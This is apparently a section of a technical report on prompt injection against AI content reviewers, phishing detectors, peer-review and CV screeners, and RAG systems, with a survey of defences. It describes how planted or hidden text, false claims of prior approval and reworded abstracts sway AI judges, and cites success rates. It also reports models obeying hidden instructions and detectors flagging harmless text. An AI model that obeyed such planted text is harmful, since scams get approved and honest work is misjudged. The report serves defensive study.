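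Under these policies, the spa's invisible review request breaks the rule on hidden text whether or not any model follows it. The betting site's footer is visible but breaks Google's separate rule against impersonating a well-known business, and the DeBank copy breaks both rules. The policies apply less clearly to the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which send their prompts straight to the visitor's assistant. That assistant may belong to another company, and its later answers may not involve Google Search.

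A search penalty also matters more to some offenders than to others. The spa could lose customers who would have found it through an ordinary search, so the risk probably outweighs the small gain from an instruction that models seldom follow. The person who copied DeBank has less to lose because they can register another web address and start again.

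## Do content moderation tools and other AI reviewers obey the material they judge?

In laboratory tests, many AI reviewers obey instructions in the material they judge, but there is much less evidence from real use. People have planted text aimed at AI filters in phishing emails, malware, academic papers and CVs. The only good evidence from real use that hidden text changed many reviews comes from a conference whose organisers planted the text themselves.

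### Scores and verdicts

Some moderation tools are classifiers trained on labelled examples to turn a text into a number, such as the probability that a comment is toxic. Google's Perspective API works this way, and *Optimus* (2025), a study of toxicity in chatbots, counted a text as toxic if Perspective gave it a probability of at least 0.5. The classifier learned its policy in training, so its input contains only the comment and no written instructions that a commenter could replace. If the commenter adds "rate this as harmless", the classifier scores those words as part of the comment, and they may shift the number a little.

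Other tools ask a general language model to judge content. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky, using a prompt that gave the model the role of moderator, defined rudeness and asked for "yes" or "no". An operator can change the policy by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. But the model's ability to follow a written policy also lets it follow instructions in the post it is judging.

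Classifiers can be misled too. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) notes that altered text can evade them entirely, and that classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text written by a model. But an attacker has to find alterations that change a classifier's score, whereas anyone can write a request to a general model in plain English.

Moderation models fall in between. They are language models with extra training in judging content, and many still read a written policy. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested five of them on harmful texts that they had correctly flagged. When a plain instruction was added, at most 7% of those texts got past each of four models, and 20% got past the fifth. With false claims that the text had already passed a check, like the one on the scam ad page, between 6% and 19% got past the one model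 where Kanwat tried them. But for each of the five models, some other kind of attack got at least 93% of the texts through. Kanwat picked the best attack for each model after seeing the results, so an attacker with a single attempt should expect a lower success rate. The extra training seems to help against obvious commands without making the models safe.

### Tests on phishing pages

In *Clouding the Mirror*, the controlled study closest to page moderation, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They made 2,000 versions of these pages, each with one of 25 messages planted in one of eight places, including meta tags, comments, invisible blocks and faint visible text. Four general models judged whether each page was phishing from its HTML, a screenshot and the web address. Without the planted messages, every model identified all ten imitations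 as phishing in all five trials.

The researchers used a short prompt and a detailed one that explained how to inspect a page. They repeated the test on 25 real phishing sites, adding nine combinations of message type and hiding place to each. The table shows the share of pages where the attack succeeded.

| Model | Imitations, short prompt | Imitations, detailed prompt | Real sites, short prompt | Real sites, detailed prompt |
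|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

These rates are far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for summaries, partly because Koide and colleagues defined success more broadly. They counted any response other than a valid "phishing" verdict, including refusals and output that software couldn't read. So the 39.9% isn't the share of phishing pages that GPT-5 called safe. The messages were also written for this task. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

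The most effective type of message described the page falsely, for example as a university's security training exercise. With the short prompt, this type succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. Like Gibney's false invoice details, such a description contains no command, so a model told only to ignore instructions might still treat it as true.

Koide and colleagues also put the message in the web address and left the HTML unchanged. Again with the short prompt, this worked on 20% of pages with GPT-5, 33.5% with Grok 4 Fast, 22% with Llama 4 and none with Gemma 3. Removing hidden text from the page would not have helped, because the message was in the address, which a phishing detector needs.

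Asking the models narrower questions only partly reduced the attack's success. In a test with 40 screenshots, the researchers asked whether a page requested login details, a check that existing phishing detectors use as an intermediate step. The attack still succeeded on 20% of the pages with GPT-5 and 25% with Llama 4.

### Judges of essays, answers and papers

Developers also use language models to grade text, and research on attacking these judges is older. JudgeDeceiver, an attack from 2024, automatically searched for text that would make a judge prefer the attacker's answer. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reported success rates of up to 73.8%, using 50 prompts per condition. Attacks on the small model Gemma 3 4B succeeded 65.9% of the time on average, more often than attacks on larger models. Attacks also worked on different models at rates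 of 50.5–62.6%, so an attack developed on a public model has a reasonable chance of working on another one.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites one set of optimised attacks that succeeded 89–99% of the time, and a benchmark of 15 attacks and 12 models in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The phishing results also depended on the prompt. The detailed prompt cut GPT-5's failures on the imitation pages by about 30 points but made Grok 4 Fast worse. An attack success rate measured on a model under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model in a product with a different prompt.

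Attackers may be able to sway an AI reviewer without planting instructions or lying. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The best rewording method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally suggested rejection. It raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The attack took about five minutes and $1 per paper and did not require knowing which model would review it. A search for planted instructions would miss this attack, and it is hard to say what the author has done wrong, since people have long polished abstracts to impress reviewers.

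### Notes to filters in mail and software

In laboratory tests reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing emails with over 90% accuracy but remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

Attackers had begun trying this on real filters by then. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware prototype containing an instruction to report that it was clean. Check Point tried it on two OpenAI models, and neither obeyed. In August, the security researcher Anurag Gawande described a phishing email, disguised as a Gmail password notice, with hidden text that seemed meant to send an AI analysis tool into long, pointless reasoning. In December, Koi Security reported a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, with a line apparently meant to assure AI scanners that the code was legitimate.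 None of these reports showed that a deployed filter had obeyed.

Software scanners also have an advantage over page reviewers because they can run a program in isolation and record what it does. A reassuring comment in the code doesn't change the program's behavior. A scam page harms people through what it tells them, so a reviewer has to judge the text.

### Hidden prompts in academic papers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post work before publication. The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny text, and asked for positive reviews, according to the report as quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such papers and found four types of prompt,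 from simple requests for praise to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper.

One defence of these prompts was that they were traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. The study of the 18 papers rejects this because the prompts consistently favoured their authors. A trap only has to make the AI add a harmless marker to the review, such as an odd word, and demanding praise does not make it work any better.

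ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, took a similar view. In a 2025 statement that Willison quotes, ICML called a hidden request for a good review an attempt to subvert peer review, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML did accept hidden prompts that only detect AI use. Among publishers, Elsevier banned AI reviewing, while Springer Nature allowed limited use with disclosure.

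The practice has since appeared in journals. In November 2026, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) also reported prompts in published papers that month. Authors can delete a prompt after review, so these cases are probably the careless ones. A retraction shows that the authors tried to influence a reviewer, but not that an AI read the paper or that the instruction got it accepted.

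### When the organisers plant the text

ICML 2026 provides much better evidence of obedience. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every match.

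*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", who review on behalf of a submission. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them.

In each of the 795 reviews, a model almost certainly obeyed hidden text in the document it was reviewing. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The compliance rate in actual reviews can't be calculated from the 795 cases, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model and left no trace. Those reviewers could have rewritten the output or removed the hidden text, and the method was public for most of the review period.

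The 80% figure does not apply to verdicts, because a model can include two extra phrases and still write the review it would have written anyway, just as Verma and Yadav's model could summarise a page in pirate talk. An instruction to recommend acceptance conflicts with the reviewer's task and is easier to recognise as an attack. The ICML case does show that hidden text reached the models through an ordinary PDF and that hundreds of people submitted the output without noticing.

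NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026. Its *Main Track Handbook* forbids reviewers to share submissions with unsanctioned language models. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper". A human could easily write that, so a match on that phrase alone would be much weaker evidence than a match on one of ICML's random pairs. The NeurIPS organisers declined to explain their method in detail, saying that this would make it less effective.

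### Hidden text in CVs

In the largest field study of documents under AI review, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing hidden injections. Their program looked for text that a person could hardly see, then used a language model to judge whether that text was an attempt at manipulation.

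The researchers call 1% a conservative minimum, but it could be slightly too high. From a manual check, they estimated that 86% of the program's finds were genuine, which would lower the share to about 0.9%. The true share could also be several times higher than 1%. The researchers read 100 CVs that their detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%.

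In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, applicants hid lists of skills, invented experience or words copied from job descriptions, but no instructions. Some did this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, presumably to get past keyword searches. In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs flagged was 0.6–0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

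These figures don't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield*, a September 2026 benchmark, more usefully counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes.

Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a person representing themselves in a US case hid prompt injections in court filings and, when caught, hid more. Lawyers who tested the idea found that only some models flagged the hidden text.

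### Do these cases predict what happens to web pages?

Most of the attempts in papers and CVs were crude, and few have been shown to benefit the people who made them. This doesn't show that page moderation is safe, because the people who try to fool it are in a different position from researchers and job applicants.

| | Web pages and ads | Academic papers | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success | Money from everyone the scam reaches | One acceptance | One interview |
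| Feedback to the attacker | Approval or rejection, often within a day | Written reviews after weeks or months | Often none |
| Human back-up | Some cases only | Normally several reviewers and an editor | Usually a recruiter or interviewer |
| Cost of being caught | An account, which may be replaceable | A retraction under the author's own name | Rejection by one employer |
| Appeal against a wrongful rejection | Often a request for another review | A reply, or another journal | Rare, since applicants seldom learn the reason |

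A scammer has more to gain than an author, gets an answer sooner and can try again under another name, so is more likely to find wording that works. An applicant who sends out fifty CVs and hears nothing back can't tell whether the hidden text helped, hurt or never reached a model.

Other differences favour the platform. The ICML cases involved people pasting a PDF into a chatbot against the rules, with no protection around the model. An ad platform can design its prompt, compare the page with the advertiser's history and limit repeated attempts. Koide and colleagues' models judged each page alone, without any of that background. Their results suggest that a general model with a simple prompt would be an unreliable moderator of hostile pages, but they don't show how often a whole platform would fail. No published field case shows this either, since the scam ad that Unit 42 found was not confirmed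 to have succeeded.

### When the innocent page is rejected

An injection can also make a reviewer reject something harmless. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested made-up feedback from a supposed human reviewer on models that moderate hate speech. The feedback reversed correct verdicts, so the models cleared hateful posts and condemned harmless ones. Because the feedback was presented as part of the review process, the result is direct evidence that models give way to apparent colleagues, but less direct evidence of what a comment on a page could do.

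Someone who wants to harm a page could also post text on it that stops the model from finishing its review. Unit 42 lists content designed to trigger a model's safety filters so that the model refuses to process the page. If a platform blocks whatever its reviewer can't assess, a rival could get a shop's product taken down just by posting a comment under it. There seems to be no documented case of this.

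A reviewer can cause the same harm by being too strict. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions from users, such as forum comments, on 81 of the 285 affected sites. A platform that treated any planted instruction as proof of the owner's dishonesty would punish the owners of those 81 sites for something a visitor had posted.

Quotations are an even more common problem. Khodayari and colleagues' search phrases appeared on 999 sites, but 714 of those (71%) had no real instruction. A simple phrase filter would have wrongly blocked these sites, including those of security writers who warn people about the attack.

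Dedicated detectors don't necessarily solve this, because they can flag harmless text too. *CAPTURE* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors, reports that PromptGuard flagged every harmless example in the benchmark's test of over-caution. Zhang and colleagues ran another detector, DataSentinel, on 10,000 CVs. It caught 87 of the 100 with hidden injections but also flagged more than nine in ten of the harmless ones. Their own program did far better, but about one in seven of its detections was a false alarm. The causes included decorative text in the background colour and watermark fragments left by file converters.

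Even a low false positive rate matters when attacks are rare. If one page in 124,000 contains a planted instruction, as in Common Crawl, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages raises about 1,240 false alarms for every real case it could find. The ratio would be lower among submitted ads, where attackers are probably more common, but nobody has published that figure.

People make the same mistake. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS in 2026, told The Transmitter that he at first rejected a paper because he found a hidden prompt in it and assumed that the authors had planted it. He changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading a discussion online. The organisers had inserted the text, and they told reviewers who asked about it not to penalise the authors. A moderator who sees one page at a time has no second example to reveal the mistake,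 and an owner who appeals may not know that the page contains the text that led to the decision.

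## Which defences fit which kind of system?

Operators can protect a system's actions much better than its judgements. Ordinary software can stop a model from sending an email or making a payment, whatever a page tells it to do. No comparable barrier exists when the attacker wants to change the model's answer, such as a summary, a ranking or an approval. Operators of systems that produce such answers have to keep planted instructions away from the model, choose a model that resists them, and check some of its answers.

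### Cleaning the page before the model reads it

The easiest defence is to leave out the parts of a page that the task doesn't need. An indexer that answers questions about garden benches needs the title, the article text and perhaps the price, but not unfamiliar HTTP headers, comments or data attributes. Khodayari and colleagues found 70% of the planted instructions they collected in headers, comments, structured data and metadata, so a system that now passes raw responses to a model can remove most such instructions with almost no effort.

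If a system needs structured data, the developer can extract individual fields with fixed rules instead of giving the model the whole block. A program that accepts only a number in the price field will reject a sentence asking for praise. A product description can contain any sentence, so the developer should treat it like ordinary page text.

Plain-text extractors drop most of these carriers, but they keep invisible paragraphs. An operator can find those by loading the page in a browser, collecting the text that a visitor can see, and comparing it with the extractor's output. On the bench page, the undrawn paragraph and the white-on-white paragraph would appear only in the extractor's version. An indexer can leave such text out, but a reviewer should keep a copy as evidence.

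The comparison is slow. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to load, and at that pace a million pages would take 347 days of browser time. If a fast text scan picks out 1% of the pages first, the browser time falls to three and a half days, but the operator misses hidden text that doesn't sound like an instruction, such as Gibney's false invoice details. Legitimate pages also hide text in collapsed menus and in answers that open on a click, so a rule that deletes all invisible text removes some useful content, while leaving visible instructions in place.

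The indexer should also store a source record with each chunk, listing the page's address, the crawl date, the part of the page it came from and, where the software can tell, whether the site's owner or a visitor wrote it. The operator can use this record to keep visitors' comments out of the index, trust unknown sites less and, during a clean-up, find everything that came from a bad page, though the record doesn't block an attack. Xu and colleagues point out that detectors and model training can reduce harm once retrieved text reaches the model, but neither prevents someone from poisoning the store.

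### Scanners and the base rate

A scanner searches page text for planted instructions, using either a list of phrases or a trained classifier. Its main weakness on the open web is that real cases are rare.

At about eight affected pages per million, a detector that catches every real case and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages flags about 10,000 clean pages along with the 8 real ones. In general, if a share p of pages contain an instruction, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the share of flags that are real is

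rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When very few pages contain injections (p is tiny), lowering the detector's false positive rate (f) helps far more than raising its detection rate (r). If eight pages in a million contain injections, the detector can wrongly flag only about eight clean pages in a million for half its flags to be correct.

The harm from wrongly flagged pages depends on what the operator does with them. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pages, few operators could pay people to read the 10,000 flagged for every million crawled. Dropping those pages from the index may be acceptable, but the loss would fall heavily on security writers who quote attacks. Removing only the suspicious passage would keep the rest of each page in the index.

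Checking pages in stages also helps, as in Google's survey of the web. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real cases, people would have to read about 108 pages per million. The real number is probably higher, because an article that quotes an attack can cause a false alarm in both checks.

The rate among submitted ads is unknown. It may be much higher, because a dishonest advertiser gains directly from misleading the reviewer and can submit many versions of a page, but most advertisers have no reason to try. The last three rows of this table therefore use assumed rates, with the same detector throughout.

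| Share of pages with a planted instruction | Real cases flagged per million pages | Clean pages flagged per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million (public web) | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |

A platform could find out which row applies to it by having people inspect the source of a random sample of submitted pages. Until it does, it can't know whether a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate is useful or wastes its reviewers' time.

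No real detector catches every attack. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A detector that searches for stock phrases would probably miss many of these. Xu and colleagues see a similar problem with planted facts, because many RAG defences look for text that stands out, but recent attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the store.

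### Marking outside text and ranking instructions

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, is meant to make the model itself treat page text as data. The software marks all outside text, and the developer instructs the model not to follow anything in the marked text. The software can put markers at the start and end, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole passage. Marking every word is safer than marking only the ends, because an attacker can imitate an end marker and continue as if the outside text were over. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting and a scanner called Prompt Shields among Microsoft's defences.

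The other method changes the model's training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above text from tools and web pages. They then trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions so that it learned to follow the higher-ranked source. An operator who rents a commercial model benefits from such training without doing anything, but can't adjust it.

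Spotlighting adds very little overhead, so there is no good reason to leave it out of a bulk reader. It still relies on the model respecting the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to infer a passage's source from its style. Both methods work best against commands and do little against false statements, such as the "security exercise" claim on Koide and colleagues' phishing pages.

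### How well current models resist

AI companies now train models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after more training against such attackers, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI used its GPT-Red evaluations for the test, so it may partly measure resistance to a style of attack that Astra had already seen in training.

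Gray Swan's benchmark is a better guide because an outside company collects the attacks. OpenAI's version has 1,810 attacks hidden in material an agent reads while coding, calling tools or using a computer. The score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours the attacks try to cause.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
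| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder, from Anthropic's card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

The sources may have used different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so small gaps in the table mean little. These differences can't explain the large gap between the best and worst models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a further figure from the same tracker, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Operators who process pages in bulk often want a cheap model they can host themselves, so the best results in the table may not apply to them.

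The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. OpenAI also has a newer model than Astra, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

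In older figures, attack success depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

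Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make an agent steal data, destroy files or move money. A model can refuse all of these and still follow an injected instruction to write "award-winning" in a summary or approve a scam page. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are good evidence about agents and a reason to prefer a recent model for any task, but they don't measure an AI reviewer's error rate.

### When the attacker adapts

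Many defence papers test against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead attacked a range of published defences with methods tuned to each one, using automated search and human testers. Most of the defences failed against most of these attacks, although their original papers had generally reported very low attack success rates. The defences that failed included prompting methods, special training and filters.

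An operator should therefore discount any success rate measured only on attacks that existed before the defence. This applies to some of the evidence for current models too. Gray Swan took the 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's test from contests earlier in 2026, so they weren't written to target Astra. Training against an attacker such as GPT-Red is a sensible response, because the attacker can change its methods as the model improves. But a determined outsider might still find an attack that GPT-Red did not.

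Adaptive attackers are also a bigger danger to systems that give them more feedback. A site owner who plants an instruction for unknown crawlers gets almost none, while an advertiser learns whether an ad was approved, and anyone can query a public AI search service as often as they like. Ad reviewers and AI search therefore most need testing against adaptive attacks, and their operators can make these attacks harder by limiting repeated submissions and queries. An ad platform could also give vaguer reasons for rejection, but honest advertisers would find it harder to correct their mistakes.

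### CaMeL and other limits on actions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence that assumes the model reading a page may be fooled and limits what can happen next. For example, it could apply when a user asks an assistant to find the price of a bench and email it to Anna.

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which fetches the page, extracts the price, looks up Anna's address and sends the email.
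2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the price.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. The policy might require the recipient's address to come from the user's contacts and never from a web page.

A planted instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the page can't add one. The protection doesn't depend on the quarantined model recognising the attack. However, developers have to write the policies, and the system works poorly on tasks that it can't plan before reading the page. In its designers' tests, it completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Microsoft's FIDES is a related design that also tracks where information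 came from and restricts where it can go.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the price is correct. If text on the page causes the quarantined model to return £24 instead of £240, CaMeL still allows the assistant to send Anna the wrong price.

That remaining weakness is enough to defeat an AI reviewer. A CaMeL program for ad review would fetch the landing page, use the quarantined model to check whether it breaks the policy, and publish the ad if the answer is no. An injection that changes the answer to "no" adds no step and sends no data anywhere it shouldn't go, so the interpreter publishes the scam as it would any approved ad. CaMeL would still stop the page from making the reviewer do anything else, such as approve another advertiser's ads, but a reviewer limited to fixed answers can't do that anyway.

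RAG systems can use simpler limits of the same kind. An operator can keep crawled pages and private documents in separate stores, stop the answer window from loading outside images, and give the answering model no tools. The first two would have blocked the route EchoLeak used. An indexer that tags pages can accept only topics from a fixed list, so injected text cannot add a claim such as "award-winning" to the tags. These limits do not ensure that a free-text summary is accurate.

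Asking a person before each risky action is another common limit. In office tasks designed to invite mistakes, OpenAI tested a written policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tasks used ambiguous requests and confusing permissions more than planted text. The model also had to apply the policy itself, so software that enforces approval should do better. But a crawler working overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to queue the action or drop it.

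### Checking an AI reviewer's verdict

Software can't distinguish a wrong approval from a right one by its form, so a platform needs a second reviewer, which should read a different representation of the page. If one model reads the extracted text and another sees only a screenshot, text hidden from visitors reaches only the first. The platform approves the ad automatically only if both models approve it, and sends disagreements to a person.

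The two models must work separately. Koide and colleagues' models saw an accurate screenshot together with the HTML, and it evidently didn't counteract the planted text. Ordinary code should combine the two verdicts, because if a third model reads both explanations and decides between them, a planted claim repeated in either one can mislead it.

This arrangement does little against a visible false claim, because both models read it. It also gives human reviewers more work. If each model wrongly rejects 3% of honest ads, up to 6% go to a person. There seems to be no published test of separate representations in ad review, so the argument for them relies on reasoning about how hidden text reaches a model.

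A platform can check a suspicious page with less computation by running the same reviewer twice, once on all the text and once without the suspicious passage. If the reviewer approves the page only when the passage is present, the passage probably caused the approval. This is close to Cui and Liu's method of tracing bad answers. The platform needs the second run only for pages it has flagged.

If a page appears to contain instructions to the AI reviewer, the platform should send it to a person, even if the model scores it as harmless. Any one of the attempts on the military-glasses page would have been enough. The platform should not reject the page automatically, because the advertiser may not have planted the text. The person should see the passage, its place in the page's source and the page as a customer sees it. The platform should also send a page to a person if the model refuses to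 review it, returns an error or gives an unreadable answer.

Sending flagged ads to human reviewers is practical only if false alarms are rare. On a platform with a million new ads a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 extra reviews, which take 500 hours of staff time at three minutes each. Requiring a combination of signals, such as hidden text on a page from a new account, would shorten the queue but miss attacks from established accounts.

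Finally, people should inspect a random sample of the ads that the system approved. Escalation can't find an injection that fooled every automatic check, because nothing marks that ad as unusual. If one approved ad in 1,000 is a scam, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Reviewers could find more scams by concentrating on new advertisers and risky products, but the platform still needs a random sample to estimate its error rate. Reviewers should visit each page from an ordinary connection, because a site that uses cloaking may otherwise show them a harmless version.

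Sampling is slower than the other checks, and some people will see a scam before it is caught. But it is the only one that lets a platform estimate how often its reviewer is wrong about ads that looked fine. A stored copy of what the model received would help staff find out whether planted text caused a mistake.

### A layered defence for RAG

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested three layers of defence on a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents. The first layer screens the user's message with a phrase list and a classifier. The second scans the retrieved chunks, labels every part of the prompt with its source, and tells the model that retrieved text can't override the operator's instructions. The third checks the answer for harmful content, text copied from the operator's instructions, and changes in the chatbot's manner.

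The table gives averages for GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| User's message only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Retrieved text and source labels only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Retrieved text and answer | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

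NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product, let 35.1% of the attacks succeed. The three layers added a median of 61.2 milliseconds to each answer, much less than the time the model takes. Combining layers helped in this test, as it did in Guo and Wei's.

The 11.3% doesn't transfer directly to poisoned web pages, because only 100 of the 284 attacks in the test set came from documents and the other 184 came from the user. The first layer doesn't process the documents, so it does little to protect a system whose users are honest. Ahmed and colleagues examined 32 attacks that passed all three layers and attributed eight to soft suggestions in retrieved documents, such as a remark at the end of an FAQ entry that proposed a different style of answer. A false claim about a product would be even harder to catch, because it needn't be harmful, copied or out of character.

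Some of the figures also need explaining. The three sources of attacks add up to 2,240, but the dataset table lists 2,840. The complete system blocked fewer harmless questions than the first layer alone, although a question that the first layer blocks never reaches the others. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second layer removes injections before they can trigger the third, but that doesn't explain the difference, because harmless questions contain no injections. They also acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows the defence. The study supports using several layers, but an operator shouldn't expect to get exactly the same rates.

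A system can defend against planted false facts by comparing sources instead of searching for commands. RobustRAG, one of the defences in Xu and colleagues' survey, processes retrieved passages and then combines the outputs, assuming that only a limited number of passages are corrupt. If one of five passages contains a false claim, the outputs from the other four can outweigh it. The method can't help when the attacker supplies most of the passages, as in PoisonedRAG, or when only one site covers the subject. Only two of the 56 defence papers in the survey address attacks on questions that the attacker doesn't know in advance.

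### What the NCSC and OWASP advise

In a post for the NCSC, David C advises developers to reduce the risk of prompt injection and the damage it could do by using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, clearly marking outside text, and keeping logs that would reveal an attack. David C is sceptical of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

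The NCSC also wants a model to lose access to privileged tools once it has read an outsider's text. Applied strictly to ad review, this means a model that has read an advertiser's page shouldn't have the sole power to approve the ad, because the advertiser has no right to approve it. That supports a second check before publication, at least for high-risk ads.

OWASP's guidance for its 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends many of the same measures. It advises developers to define the model's role, check the format of its output, filter inputs and outputs, give the system as few privileges as possible, label outside content, require human approval for high-risk actions, and test the system as an attacker would. Most of these measures suit any of the systems discussed here. The format check is the least useful for an AI reviewer, because a wrongly issued "approve" is still in the correct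 format.

### Matching defences to systems

The table lists what to do first for each system. Spotlighting, a recent model and good logs are worth having in all of them.

| System | Defences to use first | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG index of public pages | Drop unneeded carriers, compare extracted with visible text, record sources | Moderate; layered defences worked in tests, mostly on fixed attacks | Browser time and some lost honest text |
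| RAG index with private documents | The same, plus separate stores and no outside images or links in answers | Good for data leaks, weak for false answers | Fewer features and more engineering |
| Metadata or link-preview parser | Copy fields by fixed rules and label them as outside text wherever a model reads them | Follows from the design; little testing | Very low |
| Data scraper with a language model | Accept only valid values in each field and have people check sample rows | Follows from the design; little testing | Some unusual but correct data lost |
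| AI search | Judge pages separately, compare independent sources, look for the official site | Limited; small tests and laboratory rankings | More model calls per question |
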